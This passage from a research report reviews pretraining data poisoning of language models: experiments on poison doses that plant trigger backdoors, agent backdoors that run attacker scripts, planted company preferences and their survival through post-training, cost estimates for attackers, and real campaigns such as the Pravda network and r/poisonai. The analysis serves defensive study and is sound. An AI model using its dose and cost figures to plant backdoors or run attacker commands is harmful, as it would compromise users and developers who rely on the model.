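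### The percentage assumption

Until 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually set the dose as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained models on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model then went through post-training on clean data, first supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated example answers, and then preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

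Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Some models answered with gibberish every time the prompt contained the trigger, and behaved like clean models when it didn't. Another attack made models with more than a billion parameters repeat their prompts, and they leaked more than clean models did in response to a hand-written request. The third attack made models favour the attacker's side in comparisons of products and of facts. It covered 100 comparisons at once, so if the researchers divided the poison evenly, each comparison had only about a million tokens.

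The one attack that failed was meant to remove the models' safety behaviour. The models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before post-training, so post-training does not explain the failure. The trigger often just made their text incoherent. The researchers suspect that models need more examples to learn this behaviour.

They then repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned text, cutting the amount by a factor of ten each time. The attack still clearly worked when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens. But every model had trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether an attacker needs 0.001% of the training data or a million tokens regardless of the dataset's size.

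For a corpus like Dolma 3, that difference determines whether an attack is possible. Poisoning 0.1% of its training mix would take 5.93 billion tokens, or about 117 million comments of the length Graf and colleagues tested. By the earlier estimate, an attacker who commented on every suitable page in a whole crawl would get only 2.9 million comments into the corpus.

### Why more clean text does not help

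Souly and colleagues separated the two possibilities by training models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

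The researchers tested the backdoor by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and measuring the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

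The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the two percentages, all by tokens:

| Corpus | Size in tokens | Poison at 0.1% | Poison at 0.001% | 420,000 tokens as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 12 million | 120,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 260 million | 2.6 million | 0.00016% |
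| Dolma 3 training mix | 5.93 trillion | 5.93 billion | 59 million | 0.000007% |

If 250 poisoned documents are still enough for a corpus as large as Dolma 3, the attacker needs 1/14,000 of what the 0.1% assumption implies. A larger corpus also helps the attacker because it draws on more pages where someone could plant those documents.

Clean text doesn't dilute the poison, perhaps partly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text they train on. But that can't be the whole explanation, because doubling or halving the text for a model of the same size also made little difference. It probably matters more that the trigger doesn't appear in clean text, so nothing there teaches the model a different response to it. Adding clean pages makes the poisoned documents a smaller share of the training data, but the model still trains on every one of them.

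Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They resumed its training from a halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Reaching 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Outsiders can't usually reach fine-tuning data through the web, but the result makes it less likely that the constant count is specific to one setup.

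The distribution of poisoned samples across training batches had a small effect. A model trains on text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When the researchers put many poisoned samples in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would mostly land in different batches, so an attacker wouldn't need to control how they are batched.

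### Documents or tokens?

The experiment varied the number of documents but not their average length, so it doesn't show whether the model needed 250 separate documents or 420,000 tokens. The difference matters for comments because they are short. The earlier estimate of about $63 for 250 surviving comments holds if the number of documents matters. If the total number of tokens matters instead, the attacker needs about 8,300 surviving comments, which would take roughly 210,000 successful posts. Those would cost $2,100 at one cent each, or about $17,000 at the 8 cents that link sellers charged. The idea that a model needs a number of successive adjustments supports the lower estimate, but nobody seems to have tested it with documents as short as comments.

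The result also comes from a limited range of training conditions. Dolma 3's training mix is about 23 times larger than the largest corpus in the experiment. Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole mix would use about 850 tokens per parameter, while the experiment covered only 10 to 40. A backdoor that survives a fourfold change in the amount of clean text may not survive a much larger one.

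Finally, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and Souly and colleagues did not post-train these 72 models. The gibberish attack in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived post-training at a million tokens, a little more than twice the dose, but no longer clearly worked at 100,000.

### Making an agent run a command

A more useful backdoor takes much more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. It was meant to make the agent run a script of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for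 completing tasks.

They compared two triggers. One was an ordinary string that could turn up in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try produced the command:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
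|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The count over 32 tries is a suitable measure when an attacker can reach many users and needs only one success. If a single user encounters the ordinary trigger once, the attack has about a one in two chance of succeeding with the largest model.

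The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and the researchers expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they tested only three sizes, and results varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three runs of the middle-sized model had success rates of 24%, 84% and a value in between. The wording of the poison mattered even more than model size. With different wording, the same amount of poison (100 million tokens) succeeded against the largest model only 3.2% of the time with the ordinary trigger and never with the rare one.

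The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for its clean counterpart, so a developer who checked only general ability would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

Generating 100 million tokens costs as little as $25, but planting them is hard. At the roughly 200 tokens per document in this study, an attacker would need to plant 500,000 documents. If each document were posted in a comment and survived as often as shorter comments do, that would take about 12.6 million successful posts.

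Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, training one model for each combination. These are the success rates over 32 tries after all post-training:

| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% with either trigger | 0.0% with either trigger | 0.0% (ordinary) |
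| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.1% (rare), 0.0% (ordinary) | 0.0% (ordinary) | 1.4% (rare) |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6% (rare) | 20.8% (rare) | 0.8% (rare) |

250 documents were never enough here. They were only about an eighth as long as those of Souly and colleagues, so comparing them by number is a little unfair. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the successful gibberish attack used, and they had almost no effect.

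The paper's finding that the attack survives at a poison rate of 0.0005% is based on the 1.4% figure, which means that 14 of 1,000 test prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The command appeared in 0.07% of individual tries, or about one in 1,400. The same prompts without the trigger never produced it, so the effect seems to be real, and an attacker who could reach a million agents might still find it useful. But the attack succeeded slightly less often with twenty times as much poison, and it succeeded far more often on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the larger one with the same 50,000 documents. The researchers attribute the dip in the largest model to chance, since they trained only one model at each dose. Even at the full dose, success rates across three runs of the same model with the rare trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

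These runs therefore can't show whether an agent backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. If 100 million tokens are enough at any scale, an attacker would need to poison only about 0.0017% of Dolma 3. If the rate has to stay at 0.1%, the attacker would need nearly six billion tokens, more than comments could supply.

### Changing a preference

The experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests that the amount of poisoned text needed to plant a preference does not grow with the corpus, at least before post-training. This is surprising because a larger corpus would usually contain more honest opinions to counteract the planted one.

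The researchers poisoned models to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the attacker's company. They used 40 of these as poison, repeating them to reach the intended amount of poisoned text, and kept 20 for testing. A model's score was how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%.

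The paper groups its results by poison rate. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so multiplying its size by 40 and by the rate gives the number of poisoned tokens. The following table sorts the same results by that number. The last two columns show how many percentage points the poison added to a clean model's score:

| Poisoned tokens | Model size (parameters) | Poison rate, by tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
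|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
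| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After pretraining, the shift closely follows the number of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model with 260,000 poisoned tokens and the 709-million-parameter model with 284,000 shifted by similar amounts, though the poison rate was ten times higher in the first. Among models with the same 0.001% rate, the shift grew from 3 points to more than 11 as the corpus grew. The amount of unpoisoned text about Boeing and Airbus presumably grew too, but it did not cancel the effect of the poison, possibly because larger models learned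 more from each poisoned text.

The effect levels off after a few million tokens, when the models favored the attacker's company in a little over 70% of comparisons. Ten times more poison barely raised that share. At 25 cents per surviving comment, the smallest dose in the table would cost about $130 and the 2.6 million tokens about $13,000. These figures may be too low for a real training corpus, because the largest corpus in the experiment was less than a hundredth the size of Dolma 3's mix.

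Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the shift caused by the poisoned text, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the two smallest models, more poisoned text still left a larger shift, but in models with 260 million parameters or more, the amount made no consistent difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up 2.3 points above its clean counterpart with 520,000 poisoned tokens and 2.6 points above with 52 million. Differences that small could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test questions for each rivalry.

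Most of these results come from poisoned text formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Poisoned text without speaker labels worked almost as well after pretraining, adding 18.2 points in the largest model, but its effect in that model was gone after fine-tuning.

### What post-training removes

Fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the agent backdoor survived all three stages of later training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the backdoor succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had averaged only 30% before fine-tuning, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Clean training taught the model that format, which made the backdoor usable.

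The trigger probably explains much of the difference. Clean post-training data do not contain it, so post-training never corrects how the model responds to it. A planted preference affects ordinary answers, so training on thousands of ordinary answers can change it.

That explanation doesn't cover every result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted preferences survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even though each comparison had fewer poisoned tokens than the largest doses in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different fine-tuning data and different comparisons, and it is unclear which difference matters.

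Post-training can also remove a backdoor if it happens to teach the opposite behaviour. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia models that switched to German and fine-tuned them on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the same backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. Developers would normally have no reason to train against an unexpected switch to German, but they do train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is another obstacle for an attacker who wants to remove safety behaviour.

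Two recent studies planted backdoors during fine-tuning and then continued with clean training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor with a success rate above 90% stopped working after clean preference training. But in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), harmless reinforcement learning strengthened a backdoor that had hardly ever fired. A developer therefore can't assume that each further stage of clean training will weaken a backdoor. Neither study tested poison from pretraining, which may behave differently.

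Further pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, the attack's success rate declined gradually, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When poison is scattered through a web corpus, some of it arrives near the end of training, when little clean text remains to weaken the backdoor.

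All these post-training stages were small by commercial standards, with Hu and colleagues using about 144,000 examples for fine-tuning and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. They also skipped the intermediate stage of training on selected high-quality text that Olmo 3 and many other recent models go through, and they note that its effect on poison is unknown.

### Damaging the model in general

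The calculation is different for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, one poisoned and one clean, and compared how well the two predicted clean text. Their poison was gibberish or French text that followed a trigger, much like the poison in the backdoor studies. They used higher poison rates than those studies because they were looking for overall damage instead of testing the trigger.

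The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here damage is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poison rate by tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. If an attacker can insert only a tenth as much poison, the damage falls to a tenth when *a* is 1, to about a third when *a* is 0.5, and to a hundredth when *a* is 2.

The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. By a simple argument, the exponent should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to *ε*. Near those values, the error on clean text rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should rise with *ε*².

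Halder and colleagues trace this to rare examples that carry unusually large amounts of information. They show how it could happen in a simplified, exactly solvable model where the chance of an example more extreme than *t* falls as *t*^(−*q*). The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when clean examples are scarce compared with the number of features to learn, and 2 − 2/*q* when they are plentiful. For *q* = 2, these are 0.5 and 1.

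The reason for the difference also helps explain backdoors. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that has few clean examples, but is outweighed when there are many. A trigger is the extreme case, a feature with no clean examples. The researchers say that the assumptions needed to extend this simplified model to real language models have yet to be established.

For the attacker's bill, the important point is that the power law depends on the poison rate. Solving it for the number of poisoned tokens in a corpus of *D* tokens gives

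poisoned tokens needed = *D* × (damage / *C*)^(1/*a*)

If *C* and *a* stay fixed, a corpus ten times larger requires ten times as much poisoned text. But both constants changed with model size, so the amount required may grow somewhat faster or slower than the corpus.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker must poison 1% of the training tokens to do noticeable damage. That would be 87 million tokens in the study's smallest corpus, which has 8.7 billion, and 59 billion tokens in Dolma 3's training mix. Generating 59 billion tokens with the cheapest model priced earlier would cost only about $15,000, but they would fill 35 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, about five times as many as Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to Dolma 3's pool.

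The doses for the different aims compare as follows:

| Aim | Poisoned tokens needed | Evidence | Persistence through post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000, in 250 documents; 100 documents failed | Souly and colleagues, models up to 13 billion parameters | Untested at this dose; survived at 1 million tokens in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 100 million worked; smaller doses untested | *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, up to 7 billion | Survived, most clearly above 1 billion parameters |
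| Agent runs a command, ordinary trigger | 100 million for 92.7% success in 32 tries | Hu and colleagues, up to 4 billion | Survived all three stages |
| Agent runs a command, rare trigger | 100 million for 10.5%; 500,000 for 1.4% in a single run | Hu and colleagues, up to 4 billion | Survived, but weak |
| Preference for one company | 26,000 for 3 points; about 3 million for 18 | Graf and colleagues, up to 1.3 billion | Mostly lost in the larger models; survived in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* |
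| Removal of safety behaviour | More than 100 million, if possible at all | *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, up to 7 billion | The models never learned the behaviour |
| General damage | A share of the corpus, so the number grows with it | Halder and colleagues, up to 1.3 billion | Untested |

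## Who has tried to poison AI training data, and did it work?

The doses in the last section come from lab experiments, where researchers knew exactly what they had planted. On the open web, activists and propagandists publish text meant for AI models, and some of it has changed what AI assistants tell people. But in most of the well-documented cases, the assistant had looked the text up while answering.

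### Telling training from retrieval

An assistant that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or found it in a web search a second earlier. To plant a claim through search, an attacker needs one live page that the search tool happens to pick. To plant it through training, the attacker needs enough documents to get past the crawler, the filters and post-training. A developer can quickly block a site from the assistant's search results, but a claim learned in training stays until the developer retrains the model or corrects it with further training.

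The most direct test is to switch off the search tool and ask again. If the false answer persists, it comes from the model itself, although it may be made up rather than learned from training data. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model, whose files the developer has released, because the files contain no search tool.

Dates also help. Each model's training data stop at a cut-off date, so the model can't have learned a claim from them that first appeared later.

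Citations are less reliable. A link shows that the assistant found the page, but an answer without a link may still have come from a web search rather than from training. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and found that it searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to work out the sources from the wording of the answers.

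### A president, a vice president and rabies

When people asked DuckDuckGo in June 2026 whether Donald Trump was dead, the search engine's AI summary said he had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent news for AI models to absorb. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. One post said Trump had caught rabies from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026) reports that fake screenshots and an imitation news site backed up the posts.

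The false answer appeared too soon to have come from training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) described it on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and no developer could have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it in that time. The summary must have drawn on pages the search engine had found. By August, DuckDuckGo had apparently corrected the answer.

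The attack cost very little. The members seem to have done it for fun, and if 100 of them had each spent ten minutes on a post, their time would have been worth $250 at $15 an hour.

The same posts could still end up in a training corpus. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company took no action against the group because it is "clearly satire", so the posts remain online. Some models, including Olmo 3, are trained on text from Reddit. But a crude joke about the president would have to compete with a huge amount of accurate news. The method is better suited to subjects that nobody else writes about. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, gives the example of an invented cat, which Google's AI Overviews described in February as wearing a top hat and speaking Cantonese.

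### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, whose text and code Zhang and colleagues ran through the filters, is meant to disrupt AI training itself. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project began in early January 2026 and that its stated goal is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and these lead to an endless supply of faulty code. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies, a claim that rests on the source's word.

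Because site owners cooperate, the project doesn't have to pay for placement or get past moderators. Other programs have made joining even easier. Miasma, a tool for trapping crawlers, serves them Poison Fountain's material along with links that lead back to more of it, and its makers advertise its low memory use. The cost per attempt, *c*, is therefore close to zero.

General damage is the only aim that requires more poisoned text as the corpus grows. In the earlier illustration, poisoning 1% of Dolma 3's training mix took 59 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's recipe kept 13% of Poison Fountain's text. At that rate, crawlers would have to collect about 450 billion tokens of it. If each page held 1,000 tokens, that would be 450 million pages, or a fifth of a monthly Common Crawl release. A few thousand volunteers with small websites are unlikely to supply that much,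 although damage confined to a subject with few clean pages would take much less.

Landymore wrote in January that it was unclear how many sites would join Poison Fountain and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. Zhang and colleagues later tested only the filters. Their tests don't show that the project has harmed any model, and Dolma 3 can't contain its output because the corpus is older.

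### The Pravda network

Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims, runs the best-known campaign. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and wrote them for AI models more than for people. Their employer, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, had asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

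Text and domains are a small part of the cost of such a network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains, which would cost about $1,700 a year at the current minimum price of a .com name. If each of the 3.6 million articles were 500 tokens long, GPT-6 Luna could write them all for $450 at its half-price rate. The rest of the budget presumably goes to staff and servers.

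Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) instead reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, which the audit couldn't have shown. Some of the chatbots cited the network's pages, so they were retrieving those pages live.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's figure. They complained that it had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false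 claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support the claim.

All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Of the 13 questions, the five from NewsGuard produced 14 citations, and five that Alyukov and colleagues had matched to particular Pravda stories produced the other 20. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and found little evidence of deliberate manipulation, or "grooming".

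Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. An attacker would do best on subjects where no honest text competes, so a competent campaign would also produce success in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a data void on purpose. Their study does show that an ordinary user, who doesn't ask about obscure details of Pravda stories, would rarely see the network's material.

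Later audits have produced figures from 5% to 70%, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things:

| Audit | Questions about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda | Ten chatbots, number of answers not given | 33.5% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda, broad and narrow | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
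| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim, 31% used it without giving its origin, 52% refuted it |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream news had not covered | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Sources tied to hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

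The Demos figures come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a report on the British think tank's study. GDI's 70% is the highest in the table because GDI asked only about data voids and also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the figure to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral Large, close to NewsGuard's result.

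The newest and largest of these studies is also the least alarming about Pravda. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for NATO's communications research centre in Riga, recorded the sources that four AI search assistants cited during the 2026 Latvian election campaign. Pravda accounted for 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. Hostile-state sources were cited most often on well-documented subjects, which doesn't fit the data-void explanation. The language of the question mattered more. These citations did not become more frequent as the vote approached, so the researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

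GDI also ran a test close to switching off search, in which it blocked 191 known sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it. About as many answers agreed with the false claim either way, ten in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to show a modest difference. Some of the claims concerned events of summer 2026, too recent for a model to have learned in training, so other websites had probably repeated them.

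### What has reached the archives

None of these audits measures whether models were trained on Pravda content. To investigate that, DFRLab searched Common Crawl and found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network's sites publish sitemaps, which help the crawler find their pages.

As a rough estimate, if the 40,000 pages passed Dolma 3's filters as often as Graf and colleagues' pages with comments did, about 2,200 would remain. At 500 tokens per page, a model might see about 1.1 million tokens. In the experiments on company preferences, about that many tokens shifted small models by roughly 15 points before fine-tuning and three to five points afterwards. But those tokens covered three rivalries, whereas Pravda's articles cover all kinds of news, so there would be far fewer tokens for each false claim.

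DFRLab could not check whether a model had absorbed Pravda's articles. It used a completion test, giving a model the opening of a known article to see whether it would continue the text word for word. This works best on a base model, one that has not been through post-training, and the largest suitable one was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its output.

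The model reproduced only some of the older propaganda the researchers tested. It recited almost word for word a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT alleged that the United States ran biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text the researchers tried from that site. Meta may still have trained on those pages, because models mostly memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. The model also may not repeat RT's claims when asked about Ukraine, even though it can recite the article.

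Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that run news sites. Many of their pages load the text with scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive holds empty pages. Their paid press releases load normally, and the model could recite one about a Chinese television documentary. The firms probably published that release for human readers and search engines rather than for AI training.

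Counts of Pravda pages can include unrelated sites because *pravda* is the Russian word for truth, and related languages use it too. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network and found almost two million matches in 2024 alone. Two thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and some dated from 2013. Ordinary newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia have the word in their names, so the search probably counted them too. Brandizzi estimated that about 2.68% of the matching documents were hardcore propaganda, which would be some 53,000 of the matches from 2024. Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contained 28,918 documents from the listed domains. At the same percentage, fewer than 800 of them would be hardcore propaganda.

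At least one developer has reported finding such material in its own data. The Latvian company Tilde trained a model on 34 European languages and blocked a list of propaganda sites beforehand. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that anti-Ukrainian propaganda still got past the blocklist into the Russian text. The company sorted that text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. The deletions must have included plenty of honest writing on the same topics. Tilde didn't try to establish whether anyone had written the propaganda for AI models.

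### Influence without an attack

The strongest evidence that outsiders' text has changed real models involves Chinese state media, which probably nobody planted for that purpose. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

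The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the web, so they had probably seen the material in training.

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The effect persisted after ordinary post-training in English. A model trained on a large Chinese corpus from the start would probably need more than 6,400 articles for the same effect, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and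 these articles came at the end of its pretraining.

Commercial models' answers are consistent with their training data having the same effect. Waight and colleagues asked nine people to compare answers without knowing the language of the question, and these raters judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The difference might also arise because ordinary Chinese writing is more favourable to China than English writing is, and the researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

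*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes state media's influence on AI models so far as indirect and unintentional, so it falls outside this report's definition of poisoning. It still matters to the economics, because a government that already pays for state media gets whatever influence it has on AI models at no extra cost, while a private attacker has to pay for every page. The advantage is greatest in languages with little other text online. State media supply up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text in FineWeb's multilingual data, according to the same paper.

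### Are attacks rare, or do they go unseen?

State media aside, the public record contains many attempts and very little proof that any of them changed a model through training. One explanation is that such attacks bring little reward for the effort. The people behind the rabies story saw their result within weeks, whereas a poisoner has to wait much longer and may never see one. Someone who only wants a compromised model in circulation can also get one more cheaply by altering an open-weight model directly. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, did this in an hour for less than $100. An attacker would still have to persuade people to download the altered copy.

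The other explanation is that successful attacks stay hidden. Users who never trigger a backdoor have nothing to report, and outsiders can't search the training data behind commercial models. The known cases are also a biased sample, because activists announce what they are doing and propagandists use sites that researchers already watch, while a competent spy or criminal would avoid doing either.

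The lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence that there are none only if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose we start by assuming a 50% chance that at least one major model contains a planted backdoor. If existing checks would catch a backdoor 80% of the time, finding none should lower that probability to about 17%. If they would catch it only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to about 49%. The actual chance of detection is probably much closer to 5% than to 80%, since searches such as the one for tampered image domains have been small.

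Low returns are therefore a good explanation for the absence of ordinary criminals. They explain much less about governments, which can wait for years and would not advertise a success. Propaganda is neither rare nor hidden, but its effect on models trained since 2024 has not been measured.

Researchers could measure that by training two models on the same recent crawls, one with Pravda's pages and one without, and questioning both without a search tool. Any consistent difference in their answers would come from training. They could also repeat DFRLab's completion test on a base model whose training data extends past November 2025.

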